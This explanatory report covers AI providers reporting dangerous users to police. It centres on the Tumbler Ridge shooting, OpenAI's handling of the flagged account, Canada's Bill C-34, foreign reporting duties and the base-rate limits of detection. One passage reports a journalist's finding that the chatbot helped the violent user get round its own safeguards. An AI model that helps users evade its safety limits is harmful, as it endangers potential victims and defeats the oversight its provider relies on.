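# AI Providers Reporting Dangerous Users to the Authorities

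## What provider reporting is and why it became a public question

A *provider*, in this context, is a company that runs an AI model as a service and can read what users send to it. Some providers look for users who may be planning violence. Software scans the conversations, employees read some of those it picks out, and occasionally the provider makes a *referral*, which means it reports a user to the police or another authority without being asked. The practice drew little political attention until February 2026, when a mass shooting in Canada turned out to involve a user whom a provider had noticed and banned but not reported.

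### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,700 people in British Columbia. A flag is an automated mark on a conversation or account as possibly dangerous, made before any person has looked at it. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the case to decide whether the user had broken the company's usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. The fullest official description of their review is a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president for global policy. The reviewers found a violation, and the company closed the account. They saw no "credible and imminent planning", so the case fell short of OpenAI's referral threshold, meaning the facts that must be present before a provider contacts the authorities.

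The public knew nothing of this when OpenAI described its practice two months later in an August 2025 blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*. OpenAI said a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company might go to the police. The first complaints were about too much reporting. Noor Al-Sibai, writing for the technology site Futurism, described people as "incensed" that OpenAI scanned chats and might call the police.

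Meanwhile, Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it missed her. O'Leary wrote that the company found the account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five pupils and an educational assistant before killing herself. The B.C. government (2026) reported 27 wounded.

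After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town. Canadians learned of the June ban within two weeks of the attack, from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Federal ministers called the company to Ottawa on 24 February. O'Leary's letter followed two days later and stated that OpenAI had loosened its criteria and would now refer the same account. Sam Altman, the chief executive, did not apologize until April. Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) published his apology, in which he wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Turki's *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026) quotes British Columbia's premier, David Eby, calling the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

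Some of the best-known details come from newspapers rather than from OpenAI. The company has confirmed the flag, the human review, the ban, the decision not to refer and the late discovery of the second account. It has also confirmed that it considered going to the RCMP at the time, according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The account of an argument inside the company comes from the Journal, which relied on unnamed people familiar with events. It reported that Van Rootselaar had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, that about a dozen employees debated what to do, and that some of them urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it. The American magazine Mother Jones (2026) wrote that OpenAI later confirmed the sequence of events. In her letter, O'Leary confirmed the flag, the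 review and the ban but mentioned no disagreement among staff.

The contents of the two accounts are also known, for now, only through press reports. Mark Follman of Mother Jones read what he called significant portions of the chat history and described long violent fantasies about mass killings, discussions of weapons, and exchanges about school shootings on the day of the attack. He also reported that the chatbot had helped the user get round its own safeguards. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reported that OpenAI declined to answer his questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account. The answer would show whether someone or something at OpenAI passed over the same person twice, or whether a user the company had already judged dangerous enough to ban went unnoticed for months. The Canadian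 Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that a federal judge in California, hearing suits by victims, families and the province, had ordered the logs released on 8 December 2026, apart from passages on weapons and explosives.

The police already knew Van Rootselaar. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooting*, a Canadian radio station's summary of the RCMP briefing the day after the attack, lists repeated police visits to the home over several years because of her mental health. On some visits, officers detained her under the province's Mental Health Act and took her to hospital. About two years before the shooting, they seized firearms from the house, and the lawful owner later petitioned to have them back. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) quotes the RCMP's provincial commander as saying that officers had never seized the shotgun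 that police believe she used at the home, or the main gun from the school.

A referral in June 2025 would therefore have reached a police force that already had a thick file on her. The force may also have dealt with her recently, since the RCMP dated its last contact with her only to "some time last year". The chats might have told officers something new about her intentions. Eby has said that OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the shooting. That may be right, but it depends on whether officers would have acted on the referral and whether their actions would still have mattered eight months later, and neither is known. The most likely place for an answer is the public inquest that the province's chief coroner has ordered into the nine deaths, which the B.C. government (2026) describes as a forum for examining "systemic and procedural issues".

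### What counts as a referral

A provider makes a referral when it tells police or another authority about a user on its own initiative. In *legal process*, by contrast, the state demands data from a company through a warrant, court order or subpoena. The Tumbler Ridge investigation involved both. OpenAI made a referral, but only after the shooting, when it was too late to protect anyone, and on 15 February the FBI told the RCMP that the company had found two accounts. On 6 March the RCMP asked a court for a production order to compel OpenAI to hand over the names, contact details and billing records attached to those accounts, according to CTV News' *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026).

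Emergency requests are similar to referrals because the company can choose whether to disclose. OpenAI's policy on law enforcement requests (2025) allows disclosure without a court order if the company believes in good faith that someone faces death or serious injury and that the data is necessary to prevent it. If the police asked first, the company has answered a request rather than made a referral, even if it was free to refuse. The difference matters in practice because a referral creates a suspicion instead of responding to one the police already hold.

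Providers also send *mandatory reports*, which a statute requires once they know of certain facts. The main American example is child sexual abuse material. A provider that becomes aware of apparent material of this kind must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which sorts reports from many companies and passes them to the right police force. Legislators who want a similar duty for threats of violence often have this model in mind, but it fits imperfectly. Unlike an abusive image, a conversation about shooting people usually isn't itself evidence of a crime, so the reviewer who refers it is predicting what a stranger will do.

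Alerts to a user's family or friends, including those sent to the parents of teenage users, do not involve the authorities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a scheme that lets a user nominate one adult, who has a week to accept. If the software detects talk of self-harm that looks serious, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify this person, and a trained team reviews the case before any alert is sent. The alert contains no chat transcript, according to IT Brief New Zealand, a trade news site. OpenAI said in an August 2025 post that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A user who threatens others, by contrast, does not choose who is notified and usually gets no warning.

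A case passes through up to five stages between a user's chat and a police file, and different parties control the data at different stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who holds the data | The account banned in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A user writes and the model replies | The user and the provider | Scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Wall Street Journal |
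| Flag | Software marks the conversation or account | The provider, in its automated systems | Flagged in June 2025 |
| Human review | Staff read the material and dismiss it, ban the user or refer the case | The provider, whose employees have now read it | Ban, no referral |
| Referral | The provider sends the user's details, and perhaps the chats, to an authority | The provider and the authority | None until after the killings |
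| Police use | Officers compare the message with their own records, visit the person or seek more data | The police, and the courts if a case follows; the provider keeps its copy | Production order sought in March 2026 |

Most cases never get past the third stage. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company dismisses some flagged cases as low risk, and that most enforcement, including bans for violence, involves only the company and the user. A banned user can appeal, and OpenAI can reverse a mistaken ban, but it cannot take back a referral. Once officers have the message, they decide how long to keep it and what else to use it for, and the person concerned may never learn that they have it.

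A ban also stops the provider from monitoring the one account it knew to be worrying, without alerting anyone who could check on the person. A user who returns under a new account starts with a clean record unless the provider links the two accounts. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI did not make that link until the police had published the user's name.

### Comparisons and tests

Chatbot providers have left little record of their referrals, because the practice is recent and private, but older reporting systems have left a substantial one.

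US banks must file a confidential suspicious activity report with the Treasury when a transaction looks criminal, and decades of these filings show how a legal duty affects the number and usefulness of reports. But a bank can check a payment's amount and counterparties, while a chatbot provider has only a user's words, which may be fiction, anger or research.

Doorbell-camera companies, especially Amazon's Ring, built channels for police to request residents' recordings, and their history shows how such a channel develops once officers are used to it. The cameras mostly film people passing in front of a house, while a chatbot records what its own user chose to confide.

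For half a century, American courts have developed the third-party doctrine, which holds that the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional limit on government searches, generally doesn't protect information people give to a company. Any dispute over chat logs will start from the rulings on this doctrine. The leading cases concerned records the government sought, such as bank statements and dialled telephone numbers, whereas in a referral the company volunteers the contents of a conversation.

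Proposals to rely on provider reporting, or to require it, have to pass four tests. The first is detection quality. A system should find a large share of dangerous users, and a large share of the people it flags or refers should be dangerous (precision). These aims conflict, because a provider that lowers its threshold to catch more attackers will also flag more harmless users, such as novelists. OpenAI's software found Van Rootselaar's first account, so the failure that Canadian ministers complained of came later, at human review.

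Overreach harms people who pose no danger. If the system flags or refers a harmless user as dangerous (a false positive), an employee may read the user's most private conversations or police may come to their door. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the distress that needless police involvement causes individuals and families. Overreach also occurs when a company gradually starts using a channel it opened for threats to life to report lesser matters.

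A provider can face a lawsuit for staying silent, as OpenAI now does, or for reporting the wrong person. It is also unclear whether the basic American statute, the Stored Communications Act, covers chatbots. The Act restricts the disclosure of users' communications, with an emergency exception that lets a provider volunteer data when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. The judge who ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge logs found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If it does not, neither the restriction nor the exception governs reports to the authorities about chatbot users.

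The last test is accountability, meaning whether anyone outside the company can learn how it decides, check the results and correct a mistake. CP24 (2026), a Toronto news channel, reported that Eby wants a national minimum threshold because he argues that AI companies cannot be trusted to set their own. In June 2025 no outsider could have challenged OpenAI's decision, because nobody outside the company knew about it. The facts have since come out through unnamed sources, a ministerial summons and a court order. A user whom a provider wrongly reported to the police could not count on any of these.

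## Choosing the legal duty: permission, reporting, record-keeping or disclosure of policy

Giansante pointed out in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap* that in June 2025 Canada had no clear rule on what an AI company must do when it finds a user like Van Rootselaar. OpenAI was free to apply its own threshold.

A legislature has five main options. It can leave referral voluntary. It can require a provider to report any dangerous users it finds, without requiring it to look for them, or it can require both. It can make the provider keep records that police can obtain only through legal process. Or it can leave referral decisions to the provider but require it to publish its referral policy and the number of referrals it makes. A law can combine several of these, as Canada's pending bill does.

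### Leaving the decision to the provider

Voluntary referral requires little from the law beyond permission. American providers have that permission in emergencies, whether or not the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. The provider sets the threshold for referral, applies it, and can change it at any time.

*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, by Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, makes a good case for stopping there. Diab points out that health professionals who assess threats draw on a patient's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and still struggle. A provider has only fragments of conversation, mixed in with those of people writing crime novels, role-playing or venting. Diab would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each large provider, and have police and mental-health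 experts help draft them.

A provider sees only part of the evidence about a user, which is as good a reason to distrust its reassurance as its alarm. OpenAI's reviewers couldn't know that officers had once taken firearms from the house, and the officers couldn't know about the chats. Someone had to connect the two facts, which is less likely to happen when the provider decides alone whether to report. But if providers didn't decide alone, police would have to check a great many fragments to find the few that matter.

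The main weakness of voluntary referral is that outsiders can't see or enforce a company's threshold for reporting users. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said of OpenAI that "we don't understand what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold", according to Narcity's *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*. Each AI company sets its own policy, as University of Calgary law professor Emily Laidlaw noted in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026), so a conversation that leads to a police visit on one service could lead to no action on another. It is also hard to hold a company to its promises to improve. When OpenAI announced changes in February 2026, Solomon said they came without "a detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice", according to Global News' *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI’s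 changes after Tumbler Ridge* (2026).

### A duty to report, and the incentive not to look

Under a duty to report, a provider that knows of certain facts listed in a statute must tell the police or a clearinghouse, which sorts reports from many companies and passes them to the right police force. The provider doesn't have to search for such facts. American law on child sexual abuse material works this way.

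The national threshold Premier Eby wants would be a duty of this kind for planned violence. Global News quoted him asking for "clear consequences" for companies that fail to report. According to paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site, he has also argued that a legal threshold would protect companies from privacy complaints because they would be "just following the law".

A safe harbour, meaning a statutory protection from being sued over a report, would also protect the companies, but it would let them choose whether to report. Only a duty can add a penalty for failing to report, and Giansante supports that part of Eby's proposal. She observes that banks and health professionals don't set their own reporting thresholds, and she argues that companies which face no consequences for a bad threshold will tend to do nothing.

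If the law penalizes companies for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly, it gives them a reason to over-report. Diab expects defensive reporting, in which providers send police large numbers of ambiguous cases to stay on the safe side, and the experience of banks gives some support to this worry. Laidlaw called reporting every suspicion "just not workable". Some commentators would send reports first to an independent commission staffed by threat assessors. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting, but says the assessors would still be working from fragments of language. They could judge cases better if the law also let them consult police and health records, but that would be a much bigger step than creating a commission to screen reports.

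The effect of a legal duty depends on the facts that trigger it. If Parliament had copied OpenAI's June 2025 test into a statute, the company's reviewers would still have found nothing they had to report.

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), written for the Institute for Law & AI a year before the shooting, is one of the more careful treatments of reporting duties for AI. It covers catastrophic misuse, meaning attempts to use a model to build a biological weapon or to attack critical infrastructure through computer networks. It supports central reporting mainly as a way to warn other developers, rather than as a way to arrest users. If one provider bans a user, that user can move to another company's model. A user can also spread the work over several companies' models so that no single provider sees enough to worry. A body that collected reports from all of them could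 alert the others.

De Mello Barreto drew on the child-abuse statute and on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours of discovering them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Neither measure includes a duty to monitor users, which he considers an advantage because American courts have upheld the child-abuse statute partly for that reason.

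The flaw in requiring a company to report only the problems it discovers is that it can lighten its burden by discovering fewer. De Mello Barreto compares this with encrypted messaging. Meta reports abusive images it finds on public Facebook feeds, but it can't see into WhatsApp chats, which it encrypts by default. An AI company could similarly run its models on users' own devices, or use homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on data without decrypting it. Either way, the company couldn't read the conversations, and neither could the police unless they seized the device.

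It's hard to know how strong this incentive would be. Large providers also scan conversations to enforce their usage rules and avoid lawsuits like those OpenAI now faces, so a reporting duty alone probably wouldn't make them stop. Smaller adjustments are more likely and harder to detect. If the duty begins when an employee reads a conversation, a company can let software ban accounts automatically and have employees read fewer conversations. If it begins when software flags a conversation, the company must report cases that nobody has checked, and police will receive reports about novelists as well as people planning attacks. The drafter must choose one of these triggers or something in between, such as starting the duty a fixed number of days after the flag, so that the provider has time to review it.

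### A duty to look

A legislature could remove the incentive by requiring providers to scan as well as report. Every provider would then have to meet the same minimum, and a dangerous user couldn't simply choose a service that doesn't scan.

A legal duty to scan for dangerous users would make surveillance of everyone's private conversations compulsory. In the United States, a company that scans because a statute orders it to may also be carrying out a government search. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research centre, writes that even mandatory reporting of flagged conversations would mean surveillance on a scale that "sits uneasily with Charter protections" (the Charter is Canada's constitutional bill of rights). It adds that reporting is a last resort, used only once harm is imminent, whereas changes to a chatbot's design could take effect earlier.

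Lawmakers have mostly avoided this option. The American child-abuse statute expressly creates no duty to monitor, and the European and Canadian texts discussed below contain similar clauses. One exception in Canada's bill would let the regulator require technology that blocks uploads of child sexual abuse material. Software can detect known images by matching them against a list, but it cannot detect an intention to kill this way.

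Compulsory scanning would have changed nothing about Van Rootselaar's first account, which OpenAI's software found anyway, though it might have helped with the second.

### Records that police reach through a court

De Mello Barreto's other model is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which made American banks keep records of their customers' identities and transactions. Under this model, an AI provider would have to keep certain records of what users do, and police would need legal process to see them. The advantage is that nobody at the company would have to predict a crime. Officers who already suspected someone could go to a judge, and the provider would still have the evidence.

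Because chats are far more intimate than bank records, de Mello Barreto suggests limits that go beyond the banking law. Software would scan only for predefined signs of catastrophic misuse. The law could forbid bulk transfer of conversations that raised no flag, require deletion after a set period unless a warrant preserved the data, and bar police from using the data for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, even if they found evidence of other offences. Independent boards would watch for gradual expansion, and users could sue if someone improperly accessed or shared their data. He acknowledges that safeguards this extensive may prove unnecessary.

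These limits suit biological and cyber weapons better than shootings. Someone who asks for help making a pathogen more lethal is asking for part of the weapon, and a provider can draw up a fairly short list of such requests. But a person planning a school shooting may ask only questions that a novelist might also ask. A record-keeping law that covered ordinary violence would therefore need much vaguer search terms, and would lose most of the narrowness that makes the proposal tolerable.

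Records also do little to prevent an attack that police don't suspect. The RCMP didn't know about Van Rootselaar's chats, so before the killings officers had no reason to ask a court for them. The rules on identity might have made more difference, because a provider that had verified its users' identities could have recognized her when she opened a second account. But every other user could no longer have used the service anonymously.

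Canada is already debating a milder form of compulsory retention. Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act, would let the federal government require electronic service providers to keep metadata, according to JCCF (2026), an advocacy group critical of the bill. The bill would also lower the standard police must meet to get subscriber information from "reasonable grounds to believe" to "reasonable grounds to suspect". Chatbot metadata might show when and where someone used the chatbot, but the warning signs in the Tumbler Ridge case were in the text of the conversations.

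### Canada's Bill C-34

After Tumbler Ridge, Canada's federal government seemed ready to force OpenAI to change. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, said that if changes from the company were not "forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes", The Logic reported. Solomon kept "all options" on the table. Bill C-34, introduced on 10 June 2026, was more cautious. Its first-reading text, Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026), contains no duty to report users to the police.

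The bill regulates chatbots, which it defines as AI systems capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship with a user. In *Everything All At Once*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, reads this definition as covering every general-purpose assistant that remembers past sessions, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Later regulations will set how many users a service needs before the duties apply. The bill excludes private messages on social media, as did the government's previous attempt, the Online Harms Act, but it doesn't exclude conversations with a chatbot, even if the user thinks they are private.

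Section 51 requires a chatbot to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm, or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The service must suit the situation, be available at that moment, and let the user talk to a human. The section doesn't involve the police. Geist calls it the direct legislative answer to Tumbler Ridge, although it's debatable whether the violent scenarios in Van Rootselaar's first account expressed an "intention".

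Section 51 is also hard to reconcile with section 12, which says that nothing in the Act requires operators to search proactively for harmful content. A chatbot can't interrupt a user who announces a murder unless software, or the model itself, detects the announcement. In effect, the bill requires automatic detection in every conversation, though it doesn't require anyone to read or keep the results. If Parliament later added a duty to report, providers would find it harder to stay ignorant by switching detection off.

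The bill requires a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP, what information to send and how. Section 17 limits the guidelines to content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This test is much broader than OpenAI's in June 2025, because the danger need not be imminent, but the Commission could narrow it when it sets out the circumstances for notification. Before issuing the guidelines, the Commission must consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner, and it must give the Privacy Commissioner its reasons if it rejects a recommendation. The bill's list of duties for chatbot operators doesn't include following the guidelines, so a provider that ignored them would seem not to face the bill's administrative penalties, which Geist puts at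 up to 3% of global revenue or C$10 million, whichever is greater.

Section 58 turns to disclosure. Each operator must file a digital safety plan with the Commission, covering:

- the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police about such content
- the number of notifications it made
- the name of each police agency it notified
- the circumstances of each notification.

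The operator must also publish the plan, but must leave out the circumstances, and anything else about a notification that could prejudice a criminal investigation. It may also leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial or technical information. The public would normally see the criteria, the count and the names of the agencies. A provider might argue that its detailed criteria are confidential technical information, and the text doesn't clearly rule that out.

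The bigger gap is that section 58 requires the operator to count referrals, but not cases that staff reviewed and decided against referring, or referrals that turned out to be mistaken. If the bill had been in force in June 2025, OpenAI's decision not to refer Van Rootselaar would not have been counted in its published figures. Regulations can add to the list of required information, so the Commission could fix this without going back to Parliament.

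The bill before the Parliament of Canada postpones the decision on whether to require operators to notify the police. Section 128 requires the minister to review the Act within three years of that section coming into force, and every five years after that. The minister then has up to a year after completing the review to give Parliament a report, which must recommend whether to impose this duty. The question could therefore remain open for about four years after the law takes effect.

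None of this is law yet. On 5 December 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left on the bill and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). The culture minister, Marc Miller, has said he is open to "reasonable" changes (Karadeglija, 2026, *Government open to amending digital safety bill*), and the choice is largely his because his party has a majority. The hearings have been mostly about a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech. Guidelines on calling the police would come later still. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes Jacob Mantle, a Conservative MP, who told the House that the government estimated the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more before it could issue rules or guidance.

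British Columbia had asked for a requirement that AI companies report violent content to the police, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the bill lacked one, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). Miller told her that the government preferred guidelines, but she still wanted the bill to pass quickly.

Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, thinks the government was right to resist a reporting duty. He distinguishes regulating what a chatbot tells people from making a company monitor what people tell the chatbot. A low threshold for reporting could lead police to investigate harmless users. He also sees no obvious reason why such a duty would stop at chatbots, since technology companies handle nearly everything people write, including emails and text messages. In his view, the failure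 Tumbler Ridge exposed was secrecy, because a minister had to summon executives to Ottawa to learn their policy. Geist would make companies publish their standards and the number of disclosures they make to the authorities each year. If the standards then looked too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

Geist is persuasive on the risk of spread, but less so on how to judge a provider. He says the company should answer for its processes and for whether it followed them. OpenAI appears to have followed its process in June 2025, and the complaint is that the process set the bar for reporting too high. Publishing a policy doesn't reliably correct that. OpenAI had published the core of its test six months before the shooting, but did not lower the bar in time.

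### Duties in Europe, Brazil and the United States

The European Union already has a reporting duty for threats to life. Under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, hosting providers must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned when they become aware of information that makes them suspect a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The duty covers past and present crimes and those "likely to take place", and providers must hand over the relevant information they have. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor, so providers don't have to look for such crimes, and here too they have an incentive to discover less.

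Article 18 doesn't mention chatbots, so whether it covers them depends on whether they count as hosting, which means storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. ChatGPT saves conversations so that users can return to them, and hosting includes private storage such as cloud drives, not just public websites. But people use chatbots to get answers, and the storage is arguably a by-product. The case for coverage looks fairly good for saved chats, at least for the part the user typed, but weaker for temporary chats that the service soon deletes. If Article 18 does apply, a provider could be required to report a user in Lyon but have no duty to report the same user in Vancouver.

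Brazil has adopted a broader duty that isn't limited to threats to life. A presidential decree published in late May 2026 requires internet applications to proactively report crime-related content to the authorities, along with information that can identify the user, apparently without a court order. EFF, an American digital-rights group, calls this "a disastrous step beyond" the rest of the new regime, which mainly concerns taking content down. The Ministry of Justice still has to write the detailed rules. The regime is aimed at social media and other applications that curate posts, so it doesn't fit private conversations with a chatbot well.

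American federal law lets a provider decide whether to report threats of violence. De Mello Barreto wrote in 2025 that AI companies had legal ways to share urgent threats with the authorities but no clear obligation to do so. Geist likens the chatbot duties in Bill C-34 to those in California's SB 243 and New York's law on AI companions, under which providers direct users in crisis to help rather than report them to the police. SB 53, which California also passed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include a loss of control over a model, but not a user fantasizing about a shooting.

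Only a duty to report or a duty to look would have legally required OpenAI to act on what its software found in June 2025, and only if the statute had set a lower threshold than the company's own.

| Option | How it works | Best argument | Main weakness | Likely effect on the account banned in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary referral | The law permits referrals; the provider sets the threshold | Avoids flooding police with fragments that providers are poorly placed to judge | Outsiders can't see or enforce the threshold | None: this was the position at the time |
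| Duty to report what the provider finds | The provider must report once it knows of facts named in a statute | Ends self-set thresholds and penalizes silence | Rewards not looking, and encourages defensive reporting | A referral, if the statutory threshold was low enough |
| Duty to look and report | The provider must also scan for those facts | Gives dangerous users no unmonitored service to move to | Compulsory surveillance of every user, with constitutional risks | As for a duty to report; it might also have caught the second account |
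| Duty to keep records | The provider stores specified data; police need legal process to see it | Puts a judge between police and chats, and asks nobody to predict a crime | Warns no one, and builds up a store of intimate data | Probably none, unless identity checks had exposed the second account |
| Duty to publish policy and counts | The provider discloses its criteria and the number of referrals | Gives the public and lawmakers evidence at little cost to privacy | Changes no decision, and counts of referrals leave out the cases a provider let go | None directly |

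## Finding dangerous users: how detection works and how often it errs

A provider can refer only the users it notices, whether it refers them voluntarily or because the law requires it. Providers have said a fair amount about the software and staff they use to find these users, but very little about how often either is wrong. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) examines the public policies of six American AI companies and cites another researcher's finding that the companies' criteria, volumes and error rates remain largely undisclosed.

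### From scan to human review

In April 2026 OpenAI listed the main kinds of software it uses to look for violations and harmful activity: hash matching, blocklists, classifiers and reasoning models. It gave no error rate for any of them.

Hash matching finds copies of known abuse images by computing a short code, called a hash, from each file and comparing it with the hashes of the known images. Software that tries to recognize new abuse images makes more mistakes. A blocklist flags listed words or links whether they appear in a threat or a history essay.

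A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to score new text, for instance by how closely it resembles a threat. It can misjudge text because a joke and a threat may use the same words, and novelists try to make fictional threats sound real. A reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in steps before answering, can take more of the conversation into account. For example, it can factor in that the user asked for help with a screenplay ten messages earlier, but it can't check that the screenplay exists.

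Some plans become visible only across several messages. On New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier, shot himself in a truck packed with explosive material outside a Las Vegas hotel, and the blast injured seven bystanders. *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that five days earlier he had asked ChatGPT about a dynamite-like material, how much of it he could legally buy, where to get supplies on his route, and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. A target shooter might ask most of these questions and someone who cares about privacy might ask the last, but they look more suspicious together. OpenAI found them only after police had identified Livelsberger and an investigator checked for his account.

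The company then set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, which receives alerts from software that looks for users whose behavior seems to be becoming more frightening. This software flagged Van Rootselaar in June 2025.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced changes that extend the idea to ChatGPT's own behaviour. When a user's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) reported that ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. If these measures wrongly flag a novelist, the result is an interrupted chat rather than a police visit, so OpenAI can reasonably make them more sensitive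 than the ones that lead to referrals.

OpenAI's human reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, and pass the most serious cases on for deeper investigation. OpenAI says it uses them because software may pick up a worrying signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers can often, but not always, tell a screenplay from a real plan. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told the Times that false positives include people writing fiction or engaging in fantasy, and researchers who invent credible threats to see how a chatbot handles them. The researchers are especially hard to screen out because they are trying to sound dangerous.

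Reviewers also need facts that aren't in the chat. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, told the Times that judging urgency means finding out where the user lives, what they have posted on other platforms and whether they seem to have the means to follow through. Reviewers can look for some of this online.

Dangerous users are easiest to detect when they make explicit threats. In September 2026, Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged a woman in Florida who had told Claude, the company's chatbot, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Cheon and colleagues describe how staff reviewed the messages and notified law enforcement, and she was soon arrested on a written-threats charge. She had named a target and a weapon, which most people planning an attack probably won't do. But an arrest for writing a threat doesn't establish that she meant to carry it out,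 so nobody can yet count this as a correct detection of a future attacker.

No stage of detection can find an intention the user never types. Someone may plan an attack on paper, with friends or with another company's chatbot, and use ChatGPT only for homework. Software also misses problems its operators haven't set it to look for. In 2025 OpenAI failed to see how many users were having disturbing conversations because its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

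### Why most flags would be false

People planning mass attacks are so rare that even a very accurate detector would flag mostly harmless users. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider has 1 billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack during the period it monitors. The base rate, or share of users who are dangerous, is then 1 in 10 million. Suppose the software flags 99% of the planners (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). Real software would probably do worse on both measures.

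The software flags 99 planners and about 1 million harmless users. If reviewers keep 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, they refer about 89 planners and 10,000 harmless users to the police. That is roughly 112 harmless users for each planner, so fewer than 1% of the people referred are dangerous.

The general formula is:

precision = (s × b) ÷ (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, s is the share of planners who pass through both stages (0.99 × 0.90, or 0.891), and f is the share of harmless users who do (0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000). Only the base rate varies in the table.

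| Users planning an attack, out of 1 billion | Planners referred | Harmless users referred | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 89 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 8,910 | 10,000 | 47% |

The number of harmless users barely changes because nearly everyone is harmless in every row. A provider could move down the table just by counting more kinds of behaviour as dangerous, without improving its software. Serious assaults are far more common than mass shootings, so a system that looks for all serious assaults will have better precision than one that looks only for mass shootings. That higher precision is little evidence that the system can find a future school shooter.

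To bring total referrals down to about 300 while still catching 89 of the 100 planners, the provider could refer only about 210 harmless users, or 1 in nearly 5 million. It could cut the software's false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.002%. Reviewers would then receive about 20,000 false flags and, keeping 1% of them, refer 200 harmless users. Or it could leave the software unchanged and have reviewers wrongly keep only 1 false flag in 5,000. Tightening either stage this much would probably also make the provider miss more planners. If it referred only 48 of the 100 planners along with 200 harmless users, about one referral in five would be correct, but more than half of the planners would go unreported.

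OpenAI's actual total, just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, is about this size. The Times put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million, so even if every referral had been a mistake, OpenAI would have wrongly referred about 1 user in 4 million that quarter. The total doesn't show how many dangerous users OpenAI missed.

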